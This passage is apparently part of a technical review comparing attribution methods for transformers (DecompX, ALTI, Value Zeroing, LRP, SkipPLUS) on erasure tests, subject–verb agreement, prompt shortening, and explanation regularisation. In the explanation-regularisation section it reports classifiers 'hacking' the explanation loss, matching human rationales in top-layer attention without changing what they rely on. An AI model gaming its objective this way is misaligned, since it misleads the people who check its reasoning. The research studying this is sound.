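None of this suggests that either group deliberately weakened a rival method, and any comparison requires choosing some settings. A large gap is less likely than a small one to depend on those choices, so DecompX's lead over integrated gradients on SST-2 (0.627 to 0.340) is more convincing than its lead on QNLI (0.453 to 0.381). Both leads may shrink if the gradients keep their signs.

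### How much text remains

Ordinary erasure tests use only the ranking of the tokens, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 for two words produce the same result as scores of 0.51 and 0.49. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* therefore proposes soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which use a token's score to decide how much of its information to remove, instead of deleting the whole token.

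Huang and Chan found that a method can do well on a soft sufficiency test by giving every word a high score. In the form they describe, the test keeps each word's vector with a probability equal to its attribution score. High scores for every word therefore keep most of the text, and the prediction barely changes.

They demonstrated this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on IMDB reviews. Higher is better on this version of sufficiency.

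| Method | Words kept on average | Original soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores beat all three real methods because they kept over four times as many words. To correct this, Huang and Chan raise every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average score equals a target $\pi$. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 average 0.47. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.33, so the test now keeps about a third of the words. Methods with the same target keep the same expected number of words. After this correction, random scores came last for sufficiency on IMDB with both Llama and Mistral.

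The original ALTI and DecompX tests don't have this flaw, since they remove the same percentage of tokens for every method. But Huang and Chan's corrected results are a reason for caution about larger models. No method was clearly best on sufficiency across their five datasets, and most methods beat random scores only when the target was above one half. The results don't show whether the models need more context or the methods rank the top words in the wrong order. Results on BERT classifiers may therefore be a poor guide to how well the same methods would rank words for a text generator.

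### Value Zeroing's rival claim

A different erasure test puts another method ahead of ALTI. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, introduced Value Zeroing, which measures how much position $i$ uses position $j$ in one layer. It replaces the value vector of $j$ with zeros while computing the new vector for $i$, but leaves the queries, keys and attention weights alone. It then runs the rest of the layer, including the feed-forward network, and compares the result $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ with the ordinary output $\tilde{x}_i$:

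$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\big(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j},\, \tilde{x}_i\big).$$

The score is zero if removing the value vector of "key" does not change the direction of the vector at "cabinets". The method rescales each row to add up to one, then combines layers by rollout, as ALTI does. Unlike ALTI, it accounts for the feed-forward network and measures the effect of removing a token's value vector, instead of comparing a token's part of the output with the whole output.

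Mohebbi and colleagues tested it on sentences such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", hiding "do" and having BERT choose between "do" and "does". They then blanked out one token at a time, measured how much the probability of the right word dropped, and computed the rank correlation between these drops and each method's scores.

| Method | BERT before fine-tuning | BERT after fine-tuning |
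|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value Zeroing did best, but all these correlations are low. One reason may be that a single word decides the answer in these sentences. Blanking out any other word should change little, so much of the ranking the methods have to reproduce could be noise. Such figures also transfer poorly between models. Rollout, for example, reached 0.71 on a similar test with Abnar and Zuidema's small transformer.

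Modarressi and colleagues criticise this test because removing one token at a time can miss important words when another word has the same effect. In their example, "The movie was great and amusing", removing either "great" or "amusing" may leave the sentiment unchanged, so both appear unimportant. Removing several top-ranked tokens together would show that they matter. When they ran such a test with RoBERTa on SST-2 and MNLI, Value Zeroing performed poorly.

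The criticism is right about sentiment, where reviews often contain several words that express the same opinion. It is much weaker for the grammar sentences, because Mohebbi and colleagues chose them so that only one word determines the answer. Modarressi and colleagues also acknowledge that mismatched configurations may have contributed to Value Zeroing's poor results. In the original experiments, the model filled in a hidden word, while Modarressi and colleagues used models fine-tuned for classification. So Value Zeroing may well be better than ALTI at finding one decisive grammatical cue and worse at ranking many overlapping cues in a review.

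## Do the gains hold on other tests and models?

DecompX does much better than ALTI and the gradient methods in erasure tests on BERT classifiers. In other tests, the best method changes with the task and the model, and much of the evidence from outside BERT classifiers is about methods closely related to DecompX rather than DecompX itself.

### Finding the subject of a verb

One can also test explanations on a task where grammar determines which word should matter, instead of deleting words. Arras and colleagues did this with Wikipedia sentences that contain a present-tense verb. Each sentence has one to four other nouns between the subject and the verb, all of the opposite grammatical number. In a sentence like "the key to the cabinets is missing", a good explanation of "is" should give "key" the highest score.

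They labelled the subjects with an automatic grammar parser, discarded unclear cases, and kept about 29,000 sentences. BERT received the whole sentence with the verb masked, while GPT-2 and Llama received only the words before the verb. They used each method to explain the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, and counted only sentences where the model chose the right form. The table uses the same metric as the earlier tests of ALTI-Logit, the average of 1 divided by the subject's rank. "LRP" here treats the attention weights as fixed, while the AttnLRP variant also credits words for their effect on those weights.

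| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| LRP | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gradient length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
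| Random scores | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

ALTI-Logit was best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP was best on Llama, each by a clear margin. On BERT-base, plain gradient length did as well as AttnLRP, and both ranked the subject among the top two tokens in 77.5% of sentences. On Llama, gradient length was close to random.

Results were broadly similar on two other metrics, which measured how often the subject was among the top two tokens and what share of the positive scores fell on it. On the second metric, however, LRP scored slightly higher than ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 Small, 0.37 to 0.34.

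The fourth metric was a failure. It counts a token as correct if it is in the subject and has a positive score, or is outside the subject and has a zero or negative score. Random scores get 0.50, and nearly every real method did worse. Gradient lengths are never negative, so under this metric they mark every token as part of the subject. On BERT, they scored 0.04, which is about the subject's share of the tokens. Arras and colleagues conclude that there is no good reason to expect scores to change sign exactly at the edge of the subject.

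Arras and colleagues also found a labelling error in the agreement data that Ferrando and colleagues had used to test ALTI-Logit. That benchmark took the first subject in the sentence as the right answer, even if it belonged to another verb. In "the guard says the key to the cabinets is missing", it would treat "guard" as the subject of "is", when the correct answer is "key". Arras and colleagues report 0.81 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 Small, compared with about 0.60 on the mislabelled data. The error probably affects the earlier results for subjects far from the verb, where ALTI-Logit also led, so the size of that lead is hard to trust.

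### Did the models really use the subject?

The benchmark measures faithfulness only if the models relied on the subject, which they probably did in most sentences. All the nouns between the subject and the verb match the wrong verb form, yet the models chose the right one in 92% to 97% of sentences. Always choosing the plural would have been right in only 67%.

But other words can carry the same information. In "these keys to the cabinet", "these" shows that the subject is plural. BERT can also use words after the verb, such as "a gift" in "the key to the cabinets is a gift". A faithful attribution would give these words some credit, which the benchmark would count as a mistake. No method placed more than 41% of its positive scores on the subject for any model, and we can't tell how much of the rest was wrong.

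A more direct check would be to change "key" to "keys" and see whether the model's preference flips. If it flips, the subject matters in that sentence, although another word might matter more.

The best method changes between model families, and differences in which words the models rely on don't easily explain why. If Llama relied on the subject more than GPT-2 does, all the faithful methods should score higher on Llama, but AttnLRP scored higher while ALTI-Logit and LRP scored lower. Arras and colleagues say they don't yet understand the differences, given that the models have mostly similar components.

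The special marker that Llama's tokenizer puts at the start of every text may be one factor. In example heat maps from Llama-3.2-1B, ALTI-Logit gave high scores to both the subject and this marker, while AttnLRP concentrated more on the subject. The marker could push the subject down a place if the ranking includes it. This would explain only part of the pattern, because it doesn't account for AttnLRP falling behind on GPT-2, whose tokenizer adds no such marker by default.

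Arras and colleagues did not test DecompX, but they did test a version of LRP that, on BERT, should give the same attribution scores as DecompX without biases. It reached 0.64 on BERT-base, below the 0.72 for gradient length. So DecompX's large lead over gradient methods on sentiment may not carry over to grammar, even in the model it was designed for.

### Comparing scores with leave-one-out

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares LRP and AttnLRP with leave-one-out, a form of occlusion that hides one token at a time from attention and measures the change in the predicted class's logit. The paper correlates these changes with each method's scores for two BERT-base sentiment classifiers, one for single sentences from film reviews (SST) and one for full reviews (IMDB).

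On SST, LRP with frozen attention weights had a correlation of 0.52 with leave-one-out scores, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP, 0.08 for rollout and −0.05 for integrated gradients. On IMDB, it barely beat AttnLRP, 0.26 to 0.25. You et al. suggest that longer texts, like IMDB reviews, contain more correlated words, which would make leave-one-out less informative.

To find out where freezing helps, they froze the attention weights in some layers and used AttnLRP's rules in the others:

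| Layers with frozen attention weights | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| First six | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| First nine | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Last six | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Last two | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| All twelve (LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

They conclude that freezing helps most in the middle and later layers. The SST results support this, because freezing only the last six layers did slightly better than freezing all twelve. The IMDB results fit less well, because freezing the last two layers lowered the correlation and the best result came from freezing the first seven to nine. These IMDB differences are also small enough that they may not mean much.

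It is surprising that freezing helps at all, because frozen weights ignore how masking a token changes attention. You et al. argue that AttnLRP's softmax rule approximates this effect badly. The rule uses the slope of the softmax at the current attention scores, but removing a whole token is too large a change for that slope to describe. An inaccurate estimate of the effect could then be worse than no estimate. But the experiment can't confirm that the softmax rule is the cause, because freezing also removes AttnLRP's equal split between weights and values.

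The result of that equal split can also depend on the order of multiplication. Take the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the program multiplies 2 and 3 first, the three numbers get credits of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. You et al. built two small classifiers of handwritten digits that computed the same function in different orders, and AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79. These classifiers had no softmax. In a standard transformer, the softmax sits between the two multiplications and prevents this regrouping, so the problem may matter less in practice.

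A high correlation with leave-one-out also doesn't guarantee a good ranking. You et al. masked tokens cumulatively, once from the most relevant down and once from the least relevant up, and measured the gap between the two curves. A larger gap indicates a better ranking.

| Ranking | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| LRP | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.78 | 3.14 |

AttnLRP did best on SST even though it agreed much less with leave-one-out. On IMDB, where tokens were masked in blocks of 16, the leave-one-out ranking's gap was less than half that of either LRP method. This fits Modarressi and colleagues' objection that removing one token at a time can miss a word's importance when other words repeat its meaning.

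For BERT-base, whether frozen or unfrozen attention works better depends on the test. AttnLRP was better at finding the subject of a verb and at cumulative masking on SST, while LRP was better at predicting the effect of removing one word from a short sentence. LRP's results probably also apply to DecompX without biases, because the two methods are linked.

### Shortening prompts

Shortening prompts for large language models is a practical use of attributions that can also test them. In *FRUGALPROMPT*, Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025) did this with GlobEnc and DecompX. They scored each prompt's tokens with a small BERT-type encoder, kept the highest-scoring 80%, 60% or 50% in their original order, and gave the shortened prompt to one of five models: two versions of Llama-3, GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. The tasks were classifying the sentiment of IMDB reviews, summarising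 news, answering common-sense questions and solving grade-school maths problems.

GlobEnc, the older and simpler method, usually did better. With half the tokens removed, sentiment accuracy fell by about 2 to 3 percentage points with GlobEnc, but by 8 to 33 points with DecompX. A comparison on o3-mini shows how badly DecompX's selection went wrong:

| Half of the review kept | GlobEnc | DecompX |
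|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked tokens | 93.2% | 64.1% |
| Random tokens | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| Lowest-ranked tokens | 62.6% | 69.6% |

The tokens that DecompX ranked highest were less useful than a random half of the tokens, and also less useful than those it ranked lowest. This is hard to reconcile with Modarressi and colleagues' finding that BERT kept nearly all its accuracy on SST-2 when it was given only the 10% of tokens that DecompX ranked highest.

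The sign of DecompX's scores might explain the discrepancy. If the scores measured support for the positive class in every review, the top half of a negative review would keep words like "great" and lose words like "terrible", so it might look positive. The bottom half of a positive review would have the opposite problem. A random half would contain both kinds of words and do better than either, as it did. GlobEnc's scores have no sign, so they would avoid this. Raiyan and colleagues don't propose this explanation, but ranking the tokens by the absolute value of their scores would be an easy test.

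They also scored each sentence separately and rescaled DecompX's scores so that the top token in every sentence got 1. A word in a sentence about the running time could therefore rank as high as "terrible" in the sentence that gives the verdict. But GlobEnc's scores were rescaled similarly, so this can't easily explain why DecompX did so much worse.

On maths, DecompX beat GlobEnc for every model and at every prompt length. With the full prompt, o3-mini solved 96.1% of problems. With 80% of the tokens, it solved 85.0% using DecompX's selection, 72.4% using GlobEnc's, about 38% using a random selection, and 4.5% using the lowest-ranked tokens. DecompX's ranking is clearly useful here, perhaps because it keeps more of the numbers.

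None of this directly tests whether DecompX is faithful, because the scores explain the small encoder, while the accuracy is measured on a different and much larger model. Raiyan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether a token's score in the encoder predicts the harm from deleting it in the larger model. Even if the scores perfectly described how BERT used each token, they could still be a poor guide to which tokens can be deleted without reducing o3-mini's accuracy.

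None of the studies in this section ran DecompX on a decoder-only model, the type that includes GPT-2 and Llama. Most of the models given FRUGALPROMPT's prompts are text generators, but the study did not test DecompX on them. The closest evidence is the LRP results on decoder-only models, although DecompX as published has no rule for Llama's feed-forward networks.

### Skipping early layers in image models

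DecompX has done better on images, but only when the decomposition starts at a later layer. Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024) found that DecompX's maps were noisy when it followed the patches through all the layers, and much cleaner with the later start.

Starting later means treating the vectors that enter layer $l$ as if they were the input, and explaining the output in terms of those vectors. Since the best starting layer is hard to know in advance, SkipPLUS runs the method from every layer in the second half of the model and adds up the maps:

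$$\text{SkipPLUS} = \sum_{l=m}^{L-1} A(f_l)(x_l), \qquad m = \lceil L/2 \rceil.$$

Here $x_l$ is the set of vectors entering layer $l$, $f_l$ is the rest of the model from that layer on, and $A$ is the attribution method. For a twelve-layer model, this sums six maps. If each map adds up to the logit, their total is six times the logit, so dividing by six restores completeness.

Mehri and colleagues tested this on three vision transformers, two trained on everyday photographs and one on bone X-rays. They removed patches, or added them back, in order of attribution. To test plausibility, they also checked how well the maps matched the outlines of the objects. DecompX with SkipPLUS beat the original DecompX by a wide margin. It also led the other methods in every test except adding patches back on the model EVA Large, where another method was slightly ahead.

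They dropped patches from the input instead of painting over them, which probably makes the damaged inputs less strange to the model than a sentence with missing words. Removing patches at random also did little harm to these models, so adding patches back in random order scored well. This makes the deletion tests more informative than the tests that add patches back.

It is less clear what a SkipPLUS map explains. By the middle of the model, the vector at one patch contains information from other patches, so a high score for that position doesn't mean the model used that part of the image. The method seems to work because most patch vectors still largely represent their own patch. The equivalent assumption could easily be false for text. If the vector at "cabinets" already contains the grammatical number of "key" by layer six, SkipPLUS would credit "cabinets" instead of "key". Mehri and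 colleagues leave text models to future work.

Mehri and colleagues also found that ALTI with rollout did worse than random on ViT Base, where its maps were almost all zeros. They attribute this to setting negative scores to zero, combined with multiplying across layers. If the program rescaled every row to sum to one, the multiplication would preserve that total. So either whole rows were zero, the program skipped the rescaling, or nearly all the score stayed on the classification token, which the map doesn't show. ALTI did well on EVA Large, so the problem depends on the model, but the ViT Base result shows that ALTI's clipping can fail badly in a trained model.

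### Explaining real mistakes

Benchmarks with a known answer are simpler than the errors people want to explain. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied AttnLRP to mistakes that Qwen3 models made on four standard benchmarks. For each mistake, they looked for the first wrong token and a better alternative, then explained the difference between the two tokens' logits.

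Most mistakes did not qualify for this analysis. Replacing the wrong token with the alternative had to put the model back on a correct path, and the wrong token's logit had to exceed the alternative's by more than 1, making the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely.

| Benchmark | Skill | Mistakes collected | Suitable for analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
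| GAIA2 | Long tasks with tools | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% |

The most common obstacle was that no single replacement token would repair the answer, which ruled out about two thirds of the mistakes on IFEval and GAIA2. Tan and colleagues required a single-token repair to get clean cases, and a looser rule might work. In 12 cases, they tried three other replacement tokens each, and on average about 7.5 of the top ten tokens stayed the same.

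On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, a heat map of the input was enough to show a reason for most mistakes among the suitable cases. On MATH, many suitable cases remained unexplained even after Tan and colleagues traced the scores from layer to layer. In one, the model had to continue a decimal approximation of 1.0175 to the power of 20 and chose the wrong digit. The relevant numbers are all in the prompt, so a heat map can't show where the calculation failed. Explaining every suitable case would have covered only about a fifth of the mistakes on three benchmarks and two fifths on MATH.

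"Explained" also needs some care, because the researchers judged this by reading the heat maps. In the most common pattern, a model gave too little weight to an important word. For example, the smallest Qwen3 model wrote a comma when asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without any commas. In its heat map, the word "commas" had no score against writing one, while in a larger model's map it did. This explanation is convincing, but it relies on a human's view of which word should have mattered. A masking test provides better evidence, since hiding about two of the top-scoring tokens on average was enough to turn the model away from its mistake.

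Tan and colleagues also compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on the IFEval mistakes. In larger models, the scores for the instructions shifted towards the correct token, which they take as evidence that the larger models improved for the right reasons. But the scores roughly divide up the logit difference between the wrong and the correct token, so their total has to shift towards the correct token when a larger model prefers it. The instruction's increased influence is more informative, because the shift could have come entirely from other parts of the prompt.

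The GAIA2 prompts averaged more than 12,000 tokens, far too long for a simple forward decomposition. At that length, storing DecompX's decomposed token vectors between two layers would take about 470 GB, even for a model as narrow as BERT-base. A method that works backward from one logit difference is currently more realistic for explaining mistakes in long contexts, whether or not DecompX would explain them better.

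## What happened when classifiers were trained to match attributions?

Explanation regularisation trains a classifier both to predict the right label and to produce attributions that match a human rationale, the words a person marked as reasons for the label. This is meant to make the classifier rely on the same words as people, so that it depends less on quirks of its training data and does better on unfamiliar text.

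### Adding a loss for the explanation

An ordinary classifier learns by reducing a classification loss, which is large when the correct label gets a low probability. Explanation regularisation adds an explanation loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}} = \Phi\big(E(x),\, e\big).$$

Here $E(x)$ is the attribution for text $x$, $e$ is the human rationale, $\Phi$ measures the distance between them, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to that distance. The method that computes $E$ is called the guided attribution, or guide.

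Suppose a person marks only "terrible" in "The soup was terrible", so the target is (0, 0, 0, 1). If the guide gives the four words 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, the mean absolute error is (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.25. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce this error along with the classification loss. Only training uses the rationales, so the finished classifier works on unannotated text.

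*ER-Test* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compared six distances. Most of them push the scores of marked words towards 1 and those of unmarked words towards 0. Order loss only requires every marked word to score higher than every unmarked one.

Recent work on hate speech uses the same method. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) adds the explanation loss only for texts labelled as detrimental, and tries nine values of $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 10. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) applies the loss to attention and compares squared error with KL divergence, a distance between two sets of shares that depends on which set comes first. Putting the rationale first makes the loss large when a marked word gets little attention, while putting attention first makes it large when an unmarked word gets a lot.

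### What the optimiser needs from the guide

Reducing the explanation loss requires calculating how each attribution score would change if the model's weights changed slightly. The loss therefore has to use the scores themselves rather than a ranking of the words, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the ranking unchanged.

The guide must also require little computation, because training needs an explanation for every text in every pass through the data. Training one classifier for 25 passes over the 6,920 training sentences of SST-2 takes 173,000 explanations.

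Frozen coefficients cause a subtler problem. Take one attention head, and let $v_j$ be what token $j$'s value vector would add to the logit if its attention weight were 1. The token's attribution is then $s_j = \alpha_j v_j$. If training changes the model slightly, the attribution changes by

$$ds_j = \alpha_j\, dv_j + v_j\, d\alpha_j.$$

The `detach()` trick for computing LRP treats $\alpha_j$ as a constant, so it drops the second term. The attribution is still correct for the current model, but its gradient is incomplete.

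For example, suppose the head gives "soup" a weight of 0.6 and "terrible" a weight of 0.4, both values are 1, and the targets are 0 for "soup" and 1 for "terrible". The loss is the sum of the two absolute errors, and training moves each quantity against its gradient.

| Quantity | Full gradient | Gradient with detached weights |
|---|---|---|
| Value of "soup" | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Value of "terrible" | −0.40 | −0.40 |
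| Attention score of "soup" | 0.48 | 0 |
| Attention score of "terrible" | −0.48 | 0 |

The full gradient would lower the attention score of "soup" and raise that of "terrible". With detached weights, the query and key matrices get no gradient from this loss in any layer, because they affect the attributions only through the attention scores. A training step that would lower the explanation loss if attention stayed fixed could raise it once the model recomputes its attention.

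The classification loss can still train the query and key matrices, but only if the program computes it in a separate, ordinary forward pass. If the program used the detached pass for both losses, neither would train those matrices.

The gap comes from `detach()`, not from decomposition itself. DecompX multiplies every part by the model's actual attention weights, and a program can differentiate through those weights like any other numbers. ALTI has a different weakness when used for training, because it clips some scores to zero and clipped scores have zero gradient. If "terrible" gets a clipped score in some layer, the explanation loss can't directly raise that score.

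### Matching the rationale without relying on it

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether explanation regularisation really makes classifiers rely on the marked words. Earlier studies had mostly checked the attributions that training had pushed towards those words. Ferreira and colleagues also checked attributions that training had not targeted.

BigBird-RoBERTa was trained on SST-2 to match one of three attributions: top-layer attention, rollout, or gradient times input. Top-layer attention covers only one layer, while the other two cover the whole model. ALTI and DecompX required too much computation to train on, so they were used only as checks. Each result is an average over 15 random seeds.

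The group measured agreement with the rationales by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen marked token scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Random scores would get 50 percent. For methods with signed scores, they used absolute values, so a word that counted strongly against the label was still treated as one the model relied on.

The first experiment trained on the sum of the two losses, as most earlier work had. This table shows agreement on SST-2's development set:

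| Guide in joint training | Agreement of the guide, before and after | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX without the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.0 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 → 78.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 57.8 |
| Rollout | 27.9 → 28.7 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
| Gradient times input | 50.7 → 53.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 57.6 |

Training with attention as the guide made attention match the rationales far better, but DecompX's agreement with them stayed at about 58. Agreement also barely changed for gradient times input and rollout, which were used as checks on the same classifiers. The model had apparently reduced the explanation loss without changing what it relied on, which Ferreira and colleagues call "hacking" the loss.

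Two further checks support this. The group compared each method's attributions for ordinary and regularised classifiers. Except for the method used as the guide, these agreed about as well as attributions for two ordinary classifiers with different seeds. The group also measured agreement layer by layer and found that attention guidance had changed only the top layer.

For example, suppose that by the top layer the vector at "terrible" is a mixture of 80% "soup" and 20% "terrible", while the vector at "soup" still represents only "soup". If the top layer gives the position of "terrible" a weight of 0.9 and the position of "soup" a weight of 0.1, attention closely matches the rationale. But tracing both vectors back to the words gives "soup" a share of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82.

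Top-layer attention says nothing about this earlier mixing, so the loss doesn't directly penalise it. Rollout does include it. For a two-layer model with adjusted attention matrices $A^1$ and $A^2$, the rollout matrix is $R = A^2A^1$, and a small change in the weights changes it by

$$dR = (dA^2)\,A^1 + A^2\,(dA^1).$$

Because of the second term, the gradient of the explanation loss reaches the lower layer directly. With an attention guide, the gradient comes only through $dA^2$. It can still affect the lower layer, whose output determines $A^2$, but it doesn't carry information about which words that layer mixed together.

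ALTI is a partial exception to the pattern, because its agreement rose from 59.0 to 64.5 under attention guidance. ALTI's top-layer scores depend on the top layer's attention weights, so training on those weights is likely to shift ALTI's scores in the same direction. DecompX also uses the attention weights, but it follows the vectors themselves and includes the feed-forward networks, which may explain why its agreement changed so little.

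### Forcing the explanation to match

Rollout and gradient times input hardly improved even by their own measure. Ferreira and colleagues suspected that the classification loss was outweighing the explanation loss, so they trained some models on the explanation loss alone to see how low it could go. For rollout, it fell to 0.032, half the 0.064 reached in joint training. For attention, the gap was much smaller, with 0.030 alone and 0.040 in joint training.

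Raising $\lambda$ as high as 100 closed the gaps, but the classification loss rose as the explanation loss fell, and it rose more with rollout than with attention. This trade-off fits poorly with the idea behind explanation regularisation, which is that learning the right reasons should help a model learn the right answers.

The usual practice of choosing settings by classification performance can hide this conflict. Ferreira and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by classification loss, which favours values that leave the explanation loss high when it is hard to reduce. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* chooses $\lambda$ by F1, a measure of classification accuracy, which could have a similar effect.

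For their second experiment, Ferreira and colleagues therefore made a low explanation loss a requirement:

$$\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta) \le b.$$

The bound $b$ was set close to the lowest explanation loss reached without the classification loss. During training, the program adjusts the weight of the explanation loss until the model meets the bound.

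The next table adds classification results. "Other reviews" is the mean F1 over four datasets that the classifiers had not trained on: Movies (a set of long film reviews), IMDB, Yelp and Amazon.

| Training | Guide's agreement | DecompX | DecompX without the head | F1, SST-2 test | F1, other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | – | 58.5 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 90.1 |
| Joint, attention | 78.6 | 58.4 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
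| Joint, rollout | 28.7 | 58.6 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 90.9 |
| Constrained, attention | 87.6 | 57.6 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 89.8 |
| Constrained, rollout | 89.1 | 76.9 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 88.1 |
| Constrained, gradient times input | 81.5 | 61.3 | 64.8 | 91.6 | 82.0 |

Attention could meet the bound while DecompX's agreement with the rationales stayed flat, but rollout could not. Requiring rollout to match the rationales raised the agreement of DecompX without the head from 57.5 to 81.3, so these classifiers seem to rely more on the marked words. They also performed worse on SST-2 and every other dataset.

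Constrained training with gradient times input did worst on unfamiliar reviews and was also unstable. Only about one seed in three reduced both losses, so Ferreira and colleagues trained extra models to get 15 usable ones. Even among those 15, F1 on the long film reviews averaged 75.8 with a standard deviation of 15.1.

Joint training shows the opposite pattern. It slightly improved classification on other reviews but didn't visibly change reliance. Much of that gain came from avoiding bad runs. On Movies, attention guidance raised the average F1 from 91.0 to 93.1 and cut the standard deviation across seeds from 4.4 to 2.4. Perhaps the extra loss just makes training more stable, regardless of what the rationales contain. Training on shuffled rationales would test this.

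Ferreira and colleagues also looked for a way to pick the classifiers that would do best on new data. Neither F1 on SST-2 nor agreement with the SST-2 rationales predicted F1 on other reviews. Agreement with rationales on those reviews didn't predict it either.

These results come from one pretrained model and one task, and the check relies entirely on attributions. Ferreira and colleagues ran their erasure tests on the ordinary classifiers, not the regularised ones, so they didn't show that DecompX stayed equally faithful after training. Deleting the marked words from the regularised classifiers' inputs would test more directly how much those classifiers rely on them. Still, the jump from 57.5 to 81.3 under rollout shows that DecompX can detect a large change, so its flat results under attention guidance are more convincing.

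### Does the guide need to be faithful, or only global?

Using rollout as the training guide changed DecompX's attributions far more than using gradient times input did, even though rollout covers less of the model and did worse than ALTI and DecompX in erasure tests with the same kind of classifier. This experiment therefore doesn't show that training needs a more faithful guide, such as DecompX.

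The experiment therefore compares local guides with global ones, but doesn't test whether more faithful guides work better. Rollout seems to do better than attention because it covers every layer. Ferreira and colleagues did not train on ALTI or DecompX, and they list "more informed, while still efficient" global guides as an open question.

Either outcome is plausible. Training rollout to match a rationale requires attention to concentrate on the marked words along the paths through the model. This may keep the model from attending to other useful words, such as "not" or a word that shows where a clause ends. Training with DecompX would restrict attention less, because it would only require that the content reaching the output come mainly from the marked words. It might therefore do less damage to classification.

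On the other hand, relying on the marked words may itself hurt classification, in which case a guide that enforced this reliance more strictly would do more harm. SST-2's rationales are also not ideal targets. A heuristic derives them from phrase-level sentiment labels, and they cover nearly half the words of an average sentence. For rollout, the target gives every marked word an equal share, even if one of them largely determines the sentiment.

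Ferreira and colleagues also set an extreme bound, near the lowest loss a model could reach. They varied $\lambda$ more gradually, but measured the effect only on SST-2. A moderate increase in reliance might still help on other reviews.

The classifier's new reliance on the right words also transferred only partly to other text. The group annotated 50 short Yelp reviews by correcting a language model's suggestions by hand. Under constrained rollout, agreement for DecompX without the head rose from 60.3 to 67.9 on these reviews, a third of the gain on SST-2.

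### Better results on unfamiliar text

The case for explanation regularisation rests on classification results, some of them strong. Joshi and colleagues also used BigBird, with gradient times input, top-layer attention, or a learned extractor as the guide. They trained sentiment classifiers on SST and sentence-pair classifiers on e-SNLI, then tested both on data from other sources.

The explanation loss made no significant difference on the original datasets but often helped on new ones. These figures are averages over three seeds, with accuracy for the reviews and F1 for MNLI:

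| Guide and distance | Amazon | Yelp | Movies | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 46.2 |
| Attention, mean absolute error | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 50.3 |
| Gradient times input, mean absolute error | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 52.4 |
| Gradient times input, order loss | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 55.3 |

The gain of more than six points on Movies depends partly on a weak baseline. Ordinary training had a standard deviation of 6.8 points on that dataset, so one bad run out of three could lower its average a lot. Ferreira and colleagues used the same kind of guide and distance with 15 seeds and found a gain of about two points. The best distance also changed with the task. Order loss did best on MNLI, but sentiment classifiers trained with it did worse than those trained ordinarily.

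Joshi and colleagues suggest that mean absolute error works well for sentiment because squared error penalises any departure from the rationale too heavily. This is doubtful because, for scores between 0 and 1, squared error is smaller than absolute error for any partial mismatch, although its gradient is larger for large mismatches.

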